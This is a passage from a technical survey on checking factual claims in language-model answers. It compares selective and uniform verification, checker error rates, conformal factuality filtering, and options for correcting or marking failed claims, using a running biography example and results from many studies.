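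A checker can also skip splitting. *Fast and Faithful* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that reads up to 32,000 tokens of supplied documents together with the whole answer and marks each token of the answer as supported or not. On documents averaging 17,500 tokens, it caught 55% of the errors the researchers planted. A version limited to 8,000 tokens caught 6%, because it had to cut off most of the documents. Stopping after 16 of the model's 22 layers kept 97% of the F1 score with 73% of the computation. When one pass covers every claim, skipping a few saves almost no computation. But a checker that misses 45% of errors would need a second check wherever errors matter.

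### Splitting only complex sentences

ElementCheck, which Wang and colleagues published in August 2026, saves work by checking most sentences whole. It extracts the pairs of people, things, dates or numbers that a sentence explicitly connects, such as Varnholt and the flood service, and links them into a network. It then searches once for evidence on the whole sentence. If every item in the network is within three links of every other, the checker judges the sentence as a whole. Otherwise, it judges each pair. If the evidence refutes any pair, the whole sentence fails. If some pairs remain unclear, the checker rewrites them as claims and searches again.

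All three sentences of the Varnholt biography would probably count as simple, so checking the six claims would take three searches. In the researchers' tests, 37% of sentences counted as complex, mostly because their networks were in separate pieces. With GPT-4o-mini, the method used an average of 26 model calls and 21 searches per answer, compared with 45 and 34 for VeriScore. On the sentences both methods covered, their balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on supported and unsupported sentences) was almost the same, at 73.8% and 74.4%.

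The rule reduced the number of second checks. With GPT-4o-mini, the share of sentences checked a second time fell from 58.6% to 21.4%, while balanced accuracy rose slightly, from 70.5% to 71.3%. With GPT-5.1, the share fell from 74.8% to 29.2% and balanced accuracy hardly changed. But GPT-5.1 accepted 67% of the supported sentences, down from 75%, which would matter where rejecting a correct statement does harm.

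Wang and colleagues also tested whether the network picks the right sentences. They compared several ways of choosing 37% of the sentences for pair-by-pair judgment, with the same evidence and the same set of verdicts to choose from:

| How the sentences were chosen | Balanced accuracy | Extra tokens for choosing |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the network | 66.1% | 0 |
| GPT-5's rating of complexity | 65.7% | 2.5 million |
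| GPT-4o-mini's rating of complexity | 64.5% | 0.9 million |
| Number of items, sentence length or random choice | 65.1–65.7% | 0 |

The network beat random choice by less than one percentage point. Asking GPT-5 to choose used 2.5 million tokens and did no better. Extracting the network and judging the sentence also took 62% more tokens than judging the sentence directly. This comparison left out the second search, where choosing the right sentences may help most. But so far, most of ElementCheck's saving seems to come from doing fewer second checks rather than from choosing them well.

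### A cheap checker before an expensive one

In a cascade, a model that needs little compute settles the clear cases and passes the rest to one that needs more. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses a cascade to check the claims that research agents make as they work. A small NLI model compares each claim with the evidence. If it gives a probability above 0.99 that the evidence supports the claim, the claim is accepted as supported. A large language model judges all the other claims.

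The NLI model can accept a claim but never reject one, which avoids the problem with low support scores in Vinod and Erk's system. The threshold for accepting a claim must also be strict. On 659 claims from FEVER, a Wikipedia-based dataset, the model was right 98.5% of the time when its score was above 0.99, but only 86.0% of the time when its score was between 0.95 and 0.99. On 279 scientific claims, the figures were 90.1% and 71.4%.

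The NLI model settled about 40% of the claims in each set, so the cascade needed about 40% fewer calls to the large model. The cascade was right on 94.0% of the FEVER claims and 86.2% of the scientific claims, compared with 93.3% and 85.9% for the large model alone. These differences amount to about five claims and one claim, so there was no measurable loss of accuracy.

Do Rosario and Atef (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, add the comparison with random choice that most such studies lack. Their cheap model, Jev, returns a verdict and a probability but no text. When its confidence is low, the claim goes to GPT-6 Astra. They tested this on 495 claims with the evidence supplied:

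| Policy | Balanced accuracy | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 73.3% | $0.05 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 73.8% | $8.93 |
| Cascade, about 30% of claims to Astra | 74.1% | $2.92 |
| Random 31% of claims to Astra | 73.4% | $2.81 |
| Only Jev's mistakes to Astra (ideal) | 82.9% | $1.60 |

The cascade costs a third as much as Astra alone, but so does choosing at random which claims to send to Astra, and the sample is too small to distinguish between the first four accuracy figures. Choosing by confidence beat random choice by 0.7 to 2.5 points at all six budgets tested, although the confidence thresholds were chosen using the same claims. The cascade also accepted more unsupported claims than Astra did alone.

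Jev's probability distinguishes supported from unsupported claims with an AUROC of 0.87. A cascade, however, depends on how well that probability distinguishes Jev's correct verdicts from its mistakes, and the AUROC for that is only 0.72. A developer who looked only at the first figure would overestimate how well the gate works. The ideal policy in the last row shows how much a better signal could add.

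More elaborate control of the search can also add model calls without improving accuracy. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) tested an adaptive gate and three other ways of managing the search, which added two to nine times as many model calls and made the results no more accurate. A single retrieval pass had already found the complete evidence for 226 of 228 claims, and the checker had that evidence when it made 56 of its 62 errors. On AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims with evidence from the web, the checker lacked the evidence for most errors. The collection didn't contain it for 37 errors, the search failed to retrieve it for another 28, and the checker had the cited pages for only 20. Better-planned searches could have prevented some of those 28 errors, but preventing the other 57 would have required a larger collection or a better judge.

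## How many errors get through uniform and selective checking?

Checking every claim doesn't catch every error, because checkers accept many claims they should reject. The false support rate measures this. It is the share of unsupported claims that a checker wrongly passes as supported, so it corresponds to 1 − d in the break-even rule. Zheng and colleagues reported it for all the methods in their comparison with EAVer, the model that plans its searches for a whole answer:

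| Method | VeriFastScore set | FaStfact-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 64.0% | 65.6% |
| FIRE | 64.0% | 48.1% |
| FActScore | 56.6% | 47.4% |
| VeriScore | 55.5% | 50.3% |
| EAVer | 41.6% | 35.9% |
| VeriFastScore | 38.3% | 36.3% |
| GPT-4.1 without search | 74.2% | 61.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 without search | 68.8% | 42.1% |

SAFE made by far the most searches and still accepted almost two thirds of the unsupported claims. Even the best methods accepted more than a third.

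A checker can have a low false support rate simply because it rejects many claims. If about 30% of the claims in the VeriFastScore set are unsupported, as in EAVer's training examples, the published scores imply that EAVer rejected roughly 13% of the supported claims and VeriFastScore roughly 20%. VeriFastScore therefore probably achieved its slightly lower false support rate by rejecting more claims overall, including a fair number of correct ones.

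These rates are rough for two other reasons. A machine labeled the VeriFastScore set, so some of the "errors" are probably labeling mistakes. Claims were also matched loosely by wording, so "Varnholt was a hydrologist" would match "Varnholt was from Aarhus" if nothing closer were available. The rates also leave out unsupported claims that a method never extracts, even though those claims get through.

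Some errors remain even when the search finds sufficient evidence, so more searching would not fix them. Zheng and colleagues collected cases in which EAVer gave the wrong verdict despite having sufficient evidence, then trained the model on 794 corrected examples. In the version built on Qwen2.5-7B, this lowered the false support rate from 38.5% to 34.2% without reducing overall accuracy.

### A human audit with the opposite result

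Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, used VeriScore to compare ways of training models to be more factual, and then audited VeriScore. Two of the researchers independently labeled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. They agreed on 78% of the claims, and among those, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of the ones it rejected.

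These figures and VeriScore's overall agreement of 84% imply that it passed only about 6% of the unsupported claims and rejected about 20% of the supported ones. In the EAVer comparison, VeriScore passed at least half of the unsupported claims.

The difference probably comes mostly from the claims. The audit figures leave out every claim the two people disagreed on, and those are likely the hardest. The audited text also came from versions of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that makes many errors about little-known people. A search for an invented award finds nothing, so the claim fails the check. A stronger model is more likely to get one detail of a real event wrong, and the search results then seem to support the claim. A catch rate measured on one kind of text may therefore be far off for another.

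The verdicts also depend on the evidence. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against each subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points. The article passages supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. Two runs of VeriScore on the same answers produced identical lists of claims less than half the time, so one run may check a claim that the other misses.

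### Poor evidence can be worse than none

Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, tested fact-checkers on four collections of claims written by people. One checker had the highest F1 score on SciFact's scientific claims, 0.70, but scored only 0.31 on ClimateCheck, which pairs social media posts about climate with scientific abstracts. A simple word-counting classifier scored 0.59 on ClimateCheck without seeing any evidence.

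Claude Opus 4.8 also received the same claims with three kinds of evidence. The samples were small, with 63 claims from AVeriTeC and 55 from ClimateCheck.

| Evidence | Accuracy, AVeriTeC | Accuracy, ClimateCheck |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 69.1% |
| Found by a simple keyword search | 38.1% | 60.0% |
| Chosen by human annotators | 87.3% | 70.9% |

Bad search results more than halved accuracy on AVeriTeC. Part of the drop may come from the model answering "not enough evidence" when the retrieved pages were irrelevant, which is sensible but counts as wrong if the claim is true or false. The 81% accuracy without evidence may also overstate the model's ability, because its training data could have included published fact-checks of these claims.

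Letting the model ask for a second search, as FIRE does, raised its accuracy on AVeriTeC from 38.1% to 47.6%, still far below its accuracy without search. On ClimateCheck, accuracy fell to 56.4%. With a search engine this weak, a uniform policy that searches for every claim could do worse than one that skips the search when the model is confident.

Usmanova and colleagues caution that wrong labels could explain gaps of less than about five points on these collections. Two language models that reviewed 40 apparent errors agreed that 38% were labeling mistakes or open to debate.

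### Separating skipped errors from missed errors

Under a selective policy, a wrong claim can get through because the gate skips it or because the checker misses it. The expected number of errors left in an answer is the sum of the two:

$$E = \sum_{\text{checked}} p_i(1-d_i) + \sum_{\text{skipped}} p_i$$

In the forty-claim example, eight claims each have a 40% chance of being wrong, the other thirty-two each have a 2.5% chance, and a check catches 60% of wrong claims. On average, the eight contain 3.2 errors and the thirty-two contain 0.8, for a total of 4. Checking all forty leaves 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 errors. Checking only the eight leaves 2.08, of which 3.2 × 0.4 = 1.28 are errors the check misses and 0.8 are in the unchecked claims.

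Most of the errors left by the selective policy are therefore the checker's misses. The balance changes as the checker improves:

| Wrong claims caught by a check | Errors left, all forty checked | Errors left, riskiest eight checked | Of which skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% (SAFE, VeriFastScore set) | 2.56 | 2.85 | 0.80 |
| 60% | 1.60 | 2.08 | 0.80 |
| 94% (VeriScore, human audit) | 0.24 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
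| 100% | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

If the catch rate d is the same for every claim, skipping claims adds d times the number of errors in them to the errors that get through. What the gate skips therefore matters more when the checker is better. A weak checker would have missed most of the skipped errors anyway, so skipping adds few errors to an already large number. With a checker that catches 94% of errors, the selective policy leaves four times as many errors as the uniform one.

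A selective policy can also use some of the budget it saves to check its eight claims more deeply. To leave no more errors than the uniform policy with the 60% check, the deeper check has to catch 75% of the errors among those eight. That seems achievable with up to five times the budget per claim, at least where better evidence exists. With the weaker gate described earlier, which picks five of the risky claims and three safe ones, even a perfect check would leave more errors than the uniform policy, because the gate skips 1.93 errors.

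The formula assumes that skipped claims go unchecked, but systems such as EAVer judge them from memory and so catch some errors. On FaStfact-Bench, EAVer's false support rate was 35.9% with the gate and 36.1% without it. Removing the grouping or the reusable notes raised the rate to about 40%. On this test, skipping searches did not measurably increase the number of errors that got through, at least for a model trained to work with a gate.

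### When a check overturns a right answer

Checking can also reject correct claims, so counting only the errors that remain makes uniform checking look safer than it is. Suppose the checker in the forty-claim example performed as VeriScore did in the human audit, catching 94% of wrong claims and rejecting 20% of correct ones. Checking all forty claims would remove about 3.8 wrong claims and 7.2 correct ones. Checking only the eight risky ones would remove about three wrong claims and one correct one.

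Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Think Again or Think Longer?*, measured this kind of harm on reasoning problems. A small model, Qwen3-4B, solved each problem, and a gate selected which answers got a second pass. In that pass, the model devised at least two checks of its answer, such as substituting the result back into the equation, and changed the answer only if a check failed. The researchers counted the wrong answers that the second pass fixed separately from the right answers that it spoiled.

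They compared this with giving the model up to twice as many tokens for its first attempt and no second pass. The table shows the share of correct final answers:

| Test | Short first attempt only | Check every answer | Check selected answers | Longer first attempt only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 59.0% | 75.5% | 76.3% | 76.0% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 93.4% | 93.4% | 94.5% | 94.5% |
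| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 76.5% | 72.3% | not tested | not tested |

On GSM8K, checking every answer spoiled as many answers as it fixed. The gate selected only 3.0% of the answers for checking, and accuracy was 1.06 percentage points higher than when every answer was checked. On MATH500, the gate selected 48.2%. Its accuracy advantage could be due to chance, but the fall in the share of right answers spoiled, from 2.2% to 1.0%, is unlikely to be. On CommonsenseQA, checking every answer spoiled 5.9% of all answers and fixed only about 1.8%.

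The longer first attempt matched selective checking on both mathematics tests and used fewer tokens (28% fewer on MATH500). Dip and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a good length for the first attempt before adding a gate.

The 3.0% figure is weak evidence about factual text, because the gate mostly detected attempts that had run out of tokens, and a wrong year in a finished biography has no such obvious marker. Of the 1,319 GSM8K attempts, 38 ran out of tokens. A second pass raised accuracy on those 38 from 15.8% to 52.6%, a gain of 14 problems, which accounts for the whole improvement on the test. On the completed attempts, checking every answer lowered accuracy from 95.7% to 94.6%. The second pass also had no outside evidence, whereas a factual checker can consult a library catalogue.

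Two lessons probably carry over. A test of any verification policy should separately report how many errors the policy fixes and how many correct claims it spoils, since two policies with the same accuracy can spoil very different numbers of correct claims. The test should also include a version that uses the checking budget to write a better first answer instead. For factual text, that might mean giving the writing model web search, which helped a lot on HalluHard.

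### Conformal factuality

Readers can't tell from the expected number of errors how likely an answer is to contain none. If errors are independent, checking every claim gives the forty-claim answer an 18% chance of containing no errors, and checking only the eight risky claims gives it an 11% chance. These figures depend on estimates of p and d that may be wrong. Conformal factuality is designed to provide a guarantee that doesn't rely on them.

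*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced a method that filters claims by a confidence score. The score can come from any signal, such as agreement between samples.

1. Collect n answers to prompts like the ones the system will receive, split them into claims, and have people label each claim as supported or not.
2. Score every claim, with higher scores for more confidence.
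3. For each labeled answer, find the lowest threshold at which all the claims scoring above it are supported.
4. Sort these n thresholds and choose one near the top of the list. For an allowed failure rate α, the right one is number ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ from the bottom, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
5. In each new answer, keep only the claims that score above this threshold, and merge them into a shorter text.

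The guarantee is then

$$P(\text{all kept claims are supported}) \ge 1-\alpha$$

Suppose the Varnholt biography is one of the labeled answers, and its claims have these confidence scores: hydrologist 0.95, author of the book 0.85, eleven years 0.70, Aarhus 0.60, joined in 1958 0.50, and published in 1972 0.30. Aarhus is the highest-scoring unsupported claim, so this answer's threshold is 0.60. The filter would also remove the correct claim about 1958, because it scores lower.

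Suppose nine labeled answers have thresholds of 0, 0.20, 0.35, 0.40, 0.55, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90. For a target of 80%, the rule picks the eighth, 0.80. A new answer with the same six scores as the biography would keep two claims, her profession and her authorship. For a target of 90%, the rule picks 0.90, and only her profession is left. For 95%, the rule would pick the tenth threshold, but there are only nine, so the only safe choice is to keep nothing. A 95% target needs at least 19 labeled answers, and a 99% target needs at least 99.

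If the new answer comes from the same source as the labeled ones, its own threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere in the combined ranking of n + 1 answers. The probability that this threshold is no higher than the chosen one is therefore at least 1 − α, in which case every kept claim is supported. The guarantee holds even if the scores are inaccurate, but the filter then has to remove more correct claims.

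Mohri and Hashimoto labeled GPT-4's answers to 50 prompts from each of three collections themselves, because they had found many errors in crowd workers' earlier labels. They scored each claim by its agreement with five further answers and filtered out low-scoring claims. Filtering raised the share of biographies with no unsupported claims from less than a third to about 80%, while keeping around half of the claims. On questions that people had typed into Google, removing about a quarter of the claims raised the share of answers with no unsupported claims by about 15 percentage points.

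A policy could use the same threshold to decide which claims to check, skipping those above it and searching for evidence on the rest instead of deleting them. With a 90% target, the chance that the skipped part of an answer contains any unsupported claim would be at most 10%. This would limit errors among the skipped claims, but not errors the checker misses in the rest.

### What the guarantee leaves out

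The guarantee holds only on average over all prompts, so a system with a 90% target could succeed on 98% of answers about famous people and 70% of answers about obscure ones. It also holds only on average over possible sets of labeled answers. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly drew half of their 50 answers to set the threshold, the success rate on the other half had a standard deviation of about nine points. Because a developer sets the threshold once, the system's success rate could easily end up several points below the target.

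Later methods try to make the guarantee hold for particular kinds of prompt. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes a 2024 extension by Cherian and colleagues that covers chosen groups of prompts, such as topics. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) adjusts the threshold to each prompt. It uses one set of labeled answers to predict from the prompt how strict the threshold must be. It then divides the scores by this prediction and uses a second labeled set to set a common threshold. This should remove fewer correct claims on easy prompts, but it requires more labeled answers.

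The labeled answers also have to resemble the new ones. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) set thresholds with Mohri and Hashimoto's labeled GPT-4 answers and applied them to answers by a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. The success rate could fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics. A company that replaces its writing model would therefore need new labels.

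They also replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the correct claims in new answers with plausible false ones. The success rate dropped sharply below the target. Adding the same proportion of false claims to the labeled answers restored the success rate but left many more answers empty. A developer wouldn't normally know the right proportion in advance.

Chen and colleagues found that a small NLI model that compared each claim with a reference text filtered claims at least as well as much larger language models. They report that it needed over 100 times less computation, although their own estimates for gpt-oss-20b imply about 30 times less per call.

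### High targets can empty most answers

An answer with no claims left after filtering counts as a success, since it contains nothing unsupported. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, filtered answers from two models that could search up to three times per question, using 60 questions from each of three collections. At a target of 95%, between 95.8% and 97.2% of the filtered answers had no unsupported claims, but only 9.7% to 51.4% still contained any claims.

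These are the results for GPT-4o-mini:

| Questions | Target | Answers with any claims left | Claims kept | Fully supported, among answers with claims left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 90% | 51.8% | 27.9% | 83.8% |
| HotpotQA | 95% | 10.8% | 5.2% | 78.5% |
| Natural Questions | 90% | 32.0% | 19.7% | 73.9% |
| Natural Questions | 95% | 9.7% | 4.4% | 71.7% |
| TriviaQA | 90% | 78.0% | 60.3% | 89.5% |
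| TriviaQA | 95% | 48.4% | 31.1% | 95.1% |

On Natural Questions with a 95% target, a reader who received a non-empty answer had only a 72% chance that everything in it was supported. Raising the target from 90% to 95% removed most of the remaining answers without making the surviving ones more reliable. The problem seems to be the score, which measures how closely a claim resembles retrieved documents that match the question. A false claim can resemble them as closely as a true one. On TriviaQA, where the score worked better, the stricter target improved the answers that survived.

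The small number of labeled answers made this worse. Rehman and Yeh set each threshold with 30 answers, and for a 95% target the rule picks the highest of the 30 answers' individual thresholds. A single answer with a confidently stated error can raise the threshold so high that most of the other answers lose all their claims. More labels would make the threshold less dependent on one answer, but wouldn't improve the score.

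### Auditing the skipped claims

A gate needs regular checks on skipped claims, and these can take the form of a random audit. The policy thoroughly checks a small random sample of the skipped claims and uses the results to estimate how many errors the gate lets through. A conformal threshold used as a gate needs the same kind of audit.

The ordinary checker is a poor auditor because errors are so rare among skipped claims. If a check catches a share d of wrong claims and rejects a share f of right ones, the share of audited claims that it rejects is r = pd + (1 − p)f. Rearranging gives the actual error rate:

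$$p = \frac{r-f}{d-f}$$

If 1,000 skipped claims each have a 2.5% risk of being wrong, a check with d = 0.6 and f = 0.05 would reject about 64 of them, of which 49 would be right. The formula recovers the 2.5% only if d and f are accurate. If the true f were 0.06 and the developer still used 0.05, the estimate would rise to about 4.3%. Having a person check the audited claims is safer, at least until d and f are known for this kind of text.

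Auditing one skipped claim per answer in the forty-claim example raises the number of checks from eight to nine. After 400 answers, the audit would find about 10 errors if the skipped claims still had a 2.5% risk of error, and about 24 if the risk had risen to 6%. Chance would rarely produce a difference that large. Estimating the rate to within one percentage point would take about 940 audited claims. Spreading those claims over many answers is better than auditing a few answers in full, because errors about the same obscure subject tend to occur together.

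An audit this small removes almost no errors itself. Checking one of 32 skipped claims would catch at most 0.025 errors per answer. Occasional review has a larger effect in the theoretical model in *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (Gutiérrez, 2026), where people and language models pass statements to one another. Giving each false statement even a small chance of outside review shifts that network toward mostly true statements. But a statement that keeps circulating can be reviewed many times, whereas a finished answer is usually checked at most once before it reaches its reader.

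The audit's main value is therefore the labels it produces. They come from the current model and current questions, so a developer can use them to recalibrate the gate's risk scores. To reset a conformal threshold, the developer would also need some answers with every claim labeled, because the conformal guarantee applies to whole answers. If wrong doses matter more than wrong publication years, the audit can sample doses more often, as long as each sampled dose gets proportionally less weight in the overall estimate.

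## What should happen to claims that fail the check or are never checked?

A verdict improves an answer only if the system then does something about the claim. In the Varnholt biography, the checker found that *Snowmelt and Rivers* came out in 1976, not 1972. A system could handle the wrong year in at least five ways:

| Action | Resulting text | What the reader loses |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | "She published *Snowmelt and Rivers*." | Any idea of when the book came out |
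| Rewrite from evidence | "She published it in 1976." | Nothing, if the catalogue is right |
| Make less specific | "She published it in the 1970s." | The exact year |
| Hedge | "She probably published it in 1972." | No detail, but the wrong year stays |
| Label | "She published it in 1972 [library catalogue: 1976]." | Nothing, but the reader has to settle the conflict |

Deletion can remove more than the error. If the checker treats the book and its year as one claim, the book goes too.

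The best action also depends on why the claim failed. Rewriting makes sense for the year because the catalogue supplies the correct one. But the search found nothing about Varnholt's home town, so the system has no evidence for correcting "She came from Aarhus". Deleting the claim may remove a true fact. Weakening it to "She came from Denmark" makes it more likely to be true, but a job in Denmark's flood service doesn't prove it. Adding a note that no source confirms the claim keeps the detail and warns the reader. Choosing among several candidate texts, as FACTOR does, would leave any failed claims in the chosen text.

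### Rewriting from evidence

RARR, by Gao and colleagues, finds unsupported claims in a finished draft and revises them using retrieved evidence, while trying to preserve the draft's meaning. Chain-of-Verification, which Dhuliawala and colleagues published in 2023, has a model write questions about its draft, answer them separately and then revise the draft. The model answers from the same learned knowledge it used to write the draft, so it may repeat its mistakes.

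Outside evidence helps, but an automatic editor can follow the evidence and still change what the text was meant to say. Huang compares RARR with EFEC, a trained editor, on 150 drafts with the same evidence. EFEC raised a human-rated score for how well sources supported the sentences by 12.9 points, compared with 8.0 for RARR, so a test of support alone would favor EFEC. But RARR fully preserved the intent of 90% of the drafts, while EFEC did so for only 16%.

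Some systems stop rewriting before every claim passes. The system in *RH-RAG* (Singh, 2026), which writes reports from confidential documents, accepts a section once the documents support 80% of its claims. Below that level, it searches again and rewrites the failed sentences, up to three times. At 67%, the Varnholt biography would need rewriting. Correcting the year would raise it to 83%, and it would pass with the Aarhus claim still in it. The system has already found that this claim fails, so it could at least label it.

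### Replacing a doubtful detail with a vaguer one

Selective Abstraction, which Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv introduced in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026), makes uncertain claims less specific:

1. The model writes an answer and splits it into atomic claims.
2. It gives each claim a confidence score.
3. For each claim below a chosen threshold, it writes a series of increasingly vague versions. The last option is to say nothing.
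4. It scores these versions and keeps the most specific one above the threshold.
5. It merges the selected claims into a new text.

Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the model gives "in 1972" a score of 0.5, "in the early 1970s" 0.7 and "in the 1970s" 0.9. The new text would use "in the 1970s", which is true.

The method's risk measure is one minus factual precision, which is the share of claims for which an automatic checker finds no support in Wikipedia. Since a model could lower this risk by writing only vague claims, Goren and colleagues also measure how much information each claim carries:

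$$I(c) = 1 - \frac{\log|E_c|}{\log|E|}$$

E is the set of all things of the relevant kind, and E_c is the subset that fits the claim. Wikidata listed about 12.4 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39, and "born in England" scores 0.28. Replacing "London" with "England" keeps about 70% of the claim's information, while deleting the claim keeps none. Coverage is the new answer's total information divided by the original's.

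Raising the threshold lowers both risk and coverage. The next table summarizes this trade-off as the area under the risk-coverage curve, multiplied by 100, with lower values being better. The deletion method removes every claim below the threshold.

| Model | Biographies: deletion | Biographies: abstraction | LongFact: deletion | LongFact: abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.6 | 7.5 | 14.0 | 12.5 |
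| gpt-oss-120b | 60.4 | 44.6 | 36.4 | 29.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 71.0 | 59.0 | 32.4 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 47.0 | 40.3 | 15.8 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.9 | 41.1 | 30.3 | 27.3 |

Abstraction was better in all ten comparisons, by an average of 21% on biographies and 13% on LongFact. Much of the gain probably comes from allowing vaguer claims at all, rather than from the ordered series, because Selective Abstraction was only 7–8% better on average than simply asking the model to revise each doubtful claim. Chain-of-Verification did considerably worse, with risk at the same coverage averaging 16 percentage points higher on biographies and 21 higher on LongFact.

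A safer answer isn't always more useful. When language models compared 100 pairs of answers, they chose the abstracted version in 58, the original in 21 and neither in 21. But for GPT-5.2, they chose the original in 12 of 20 pairs and the abstracted version in only three, often because both were about equally correct and the original said more. Yet GPT-5.2 had the largest improvement in the table, on biographies, so a better trade-off between risk and coverage doesn't guarantee an answer that people would choose. Abstraction may be even less attractive for newer models if they make fewer errors.

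The method relies on the model's own confidence and doesn't search for evidence before editing, so a mistake the model is confident about stays in full detail. A verification policy could instead search first and use abstraction when the search finds neither support for the claim nor a replacement. The vaguer claim would then need its own check.

### Correcting answers about heart disease

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* describes an experiment in which failed claims were rewritten and checked again. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions from memory. GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller model, split each answer into claims and compared them with passages from the guidelines. GPT-5.4 then rewrote any claims that GPT-4.1-mini had refuted, and GPT-4.1-mini checked the new answer. The process stopped when no claims were refuted or after three rewrites. The experiment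 used four search setups, with three runs of each, and produced 1,920 final answers.

The checker refuted 606 claims in the first round, counting repeats. A manual audit found that 284 of these were genuine errors and 235 were the checker's mistakes. The other 87 agreed with a different source or a different edition of the guidelines. After correction, the researchers counted 32 answers with genuine errors. The whole project cost $51.82, including $35.42 for running the system, or about two cents per answer.

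The number of wrong claims fell from 284 to 49, a reduction of about 83%. The study calls the reduction roughly an order of magnitude, but that figure compares the 284 wrong claims with the 32 answers that contained the 49. Rewriting introduced 17 of those 49 errors, in some cases by changing claims that were right.

The 49 also include only claims that the checker still refuted at the end. A clinician reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts, and the results suggest that 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong, which would be about 450 errors, or nearly one for every four answers. The estimate is rough (95% interval, 95 to 963), but even its lower end is well above 49. Most of the remaining errors therefore probably never reached the rewriting step.

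GPT-5.4 also checked the 606 rejections, using the same instructions and passages as the first checker. In 113 cases, it agreed with a rejection that had been labeled a checker error in the audit. Both models may have misread the passages in the same way, or the audit may sometimes be wrong. The clinician confirmed the labels for genuine errors but not those for checker errors. If the checkers were right in all 113 cases, the share of first-round rejections that were genuine errors would rise from 47% to 66%.

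Rewriting a claim only when both checkers reject it would prevent some of the damage. By the audit's labels, 61% of the claims that both rejected were wrong, but this rule would leave 50 other errors uncorrected. Disagreement between the checkers is a good reason to have a person review the claim. Among the accepted claims that the clinician reviewed, three of the 11 that the second checker disputed were wrong, compared with two of the other 89.

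### What a missing mark suggests

A selective policy also leaves many claims unchecked. If an answer marks only the claims that failed, readers may assume that the rest passed. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues found this problem with news headlines in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020). In their first experiment, with 5,271 people, adding "disputed" warnings to half of the false headlines made the unmarked headlines seem slightly more accurate, whether they were true or false.

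A second experiment used more obvious marks and asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing. One group saw no marks. Another saw "FALSE" on three quarters of the false headlines, and a third saw those marks plus "TRUE" on three quarters of the true headlines.

| Headline | No marks | "FALSE" only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, marked | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unmarked | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
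| True, marked | – | – | 46.0% |
| True, unmarked | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |

When only "FALSE" marks were used, 38.3% of participants thought fact-checkers had verified the unmarked headlines. Adding "TRUE" marks reduced this to 16.0% and eliminated the implied truth effect, but it also made people less willing to share true headlines that had no mark.

Trusting unmarked headlines more is partly reasonable. In the "FALSE"-only group, 16 of the 20 unmarked headlines were true, compared with half of all headlines. The harm comes from the four false headlines left unmarked. By these figures, marking a false headline reduces sharing of it by 13.7 points, while leaving it unmarked when others are marked increases sharing by 6.4 points. Marks therefore reduce the sharing of false headlines overall only if they cover at least about a third of them.

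If the same ratio held for claims in AI answers, partial marking could be harmful when the checker is weak. In the forty-claim example, checking the riskiest eight claims would flag 48% of all the errors if the checker caught 60% of the errors among those eight, but only 29% if it caught 36%, as SAFE does.

Labels on AI-generated images may have a similar effect. In a survey reported in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), such labels made people more likely to believe misleading claims illustrated with unlabeled, human-made images. The researchers suggest implied truth as one possible explanation.

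For AI-written text, the evidence is less direct. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a way to highlight uncertain phrases, warns that readers may reasonably assume someone has checked the rest. For *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users. One took high confidence to mean "you double-checked, you verified". In their experiment with 5,151 people, confidence and source marks had small effects on how accurate an answer seemed, and these effects disappeared once people learned whether it was right. But those marks applied to whole answers. A better test would show people the same answer with no marks, with marks on failed claims only, and with marks for every outcome, then ask how much they trust each claim.

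### Should an answer show which claims the system checked?

The main argument for showing each claim's verification status is that readers can't otherwise distinguish a claim that passed from one that the system skipped. Marks can also greatly change how true readers think a passage is. In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to rate the truth of accurate and invented passages from 0 to 10. Without marks, the average ratings were 5.8 for accurate passages and 6.3 for invented ones. With a sidebar that counted verified claims, such as "5/5", the averages were 8.1 for accurate passages and 3.9 for invented ones.

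But the researchers set those counts by hand, so the counts were always right. Their automatic score had an AUROC of only 0.54 on 200 real answers. In *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025), highlights that linked an answer to facts in the question helped people recognize correct answers, but also made them more likely to accept wrong ones.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment on warnings about uncertainty, in which 400 people solved reasoning and estimation problems with AI advice. Disclaimers and highlighting of uncertain words reduced overreliance in some conditions, but generally didn't help people judge when to rely on the advice.

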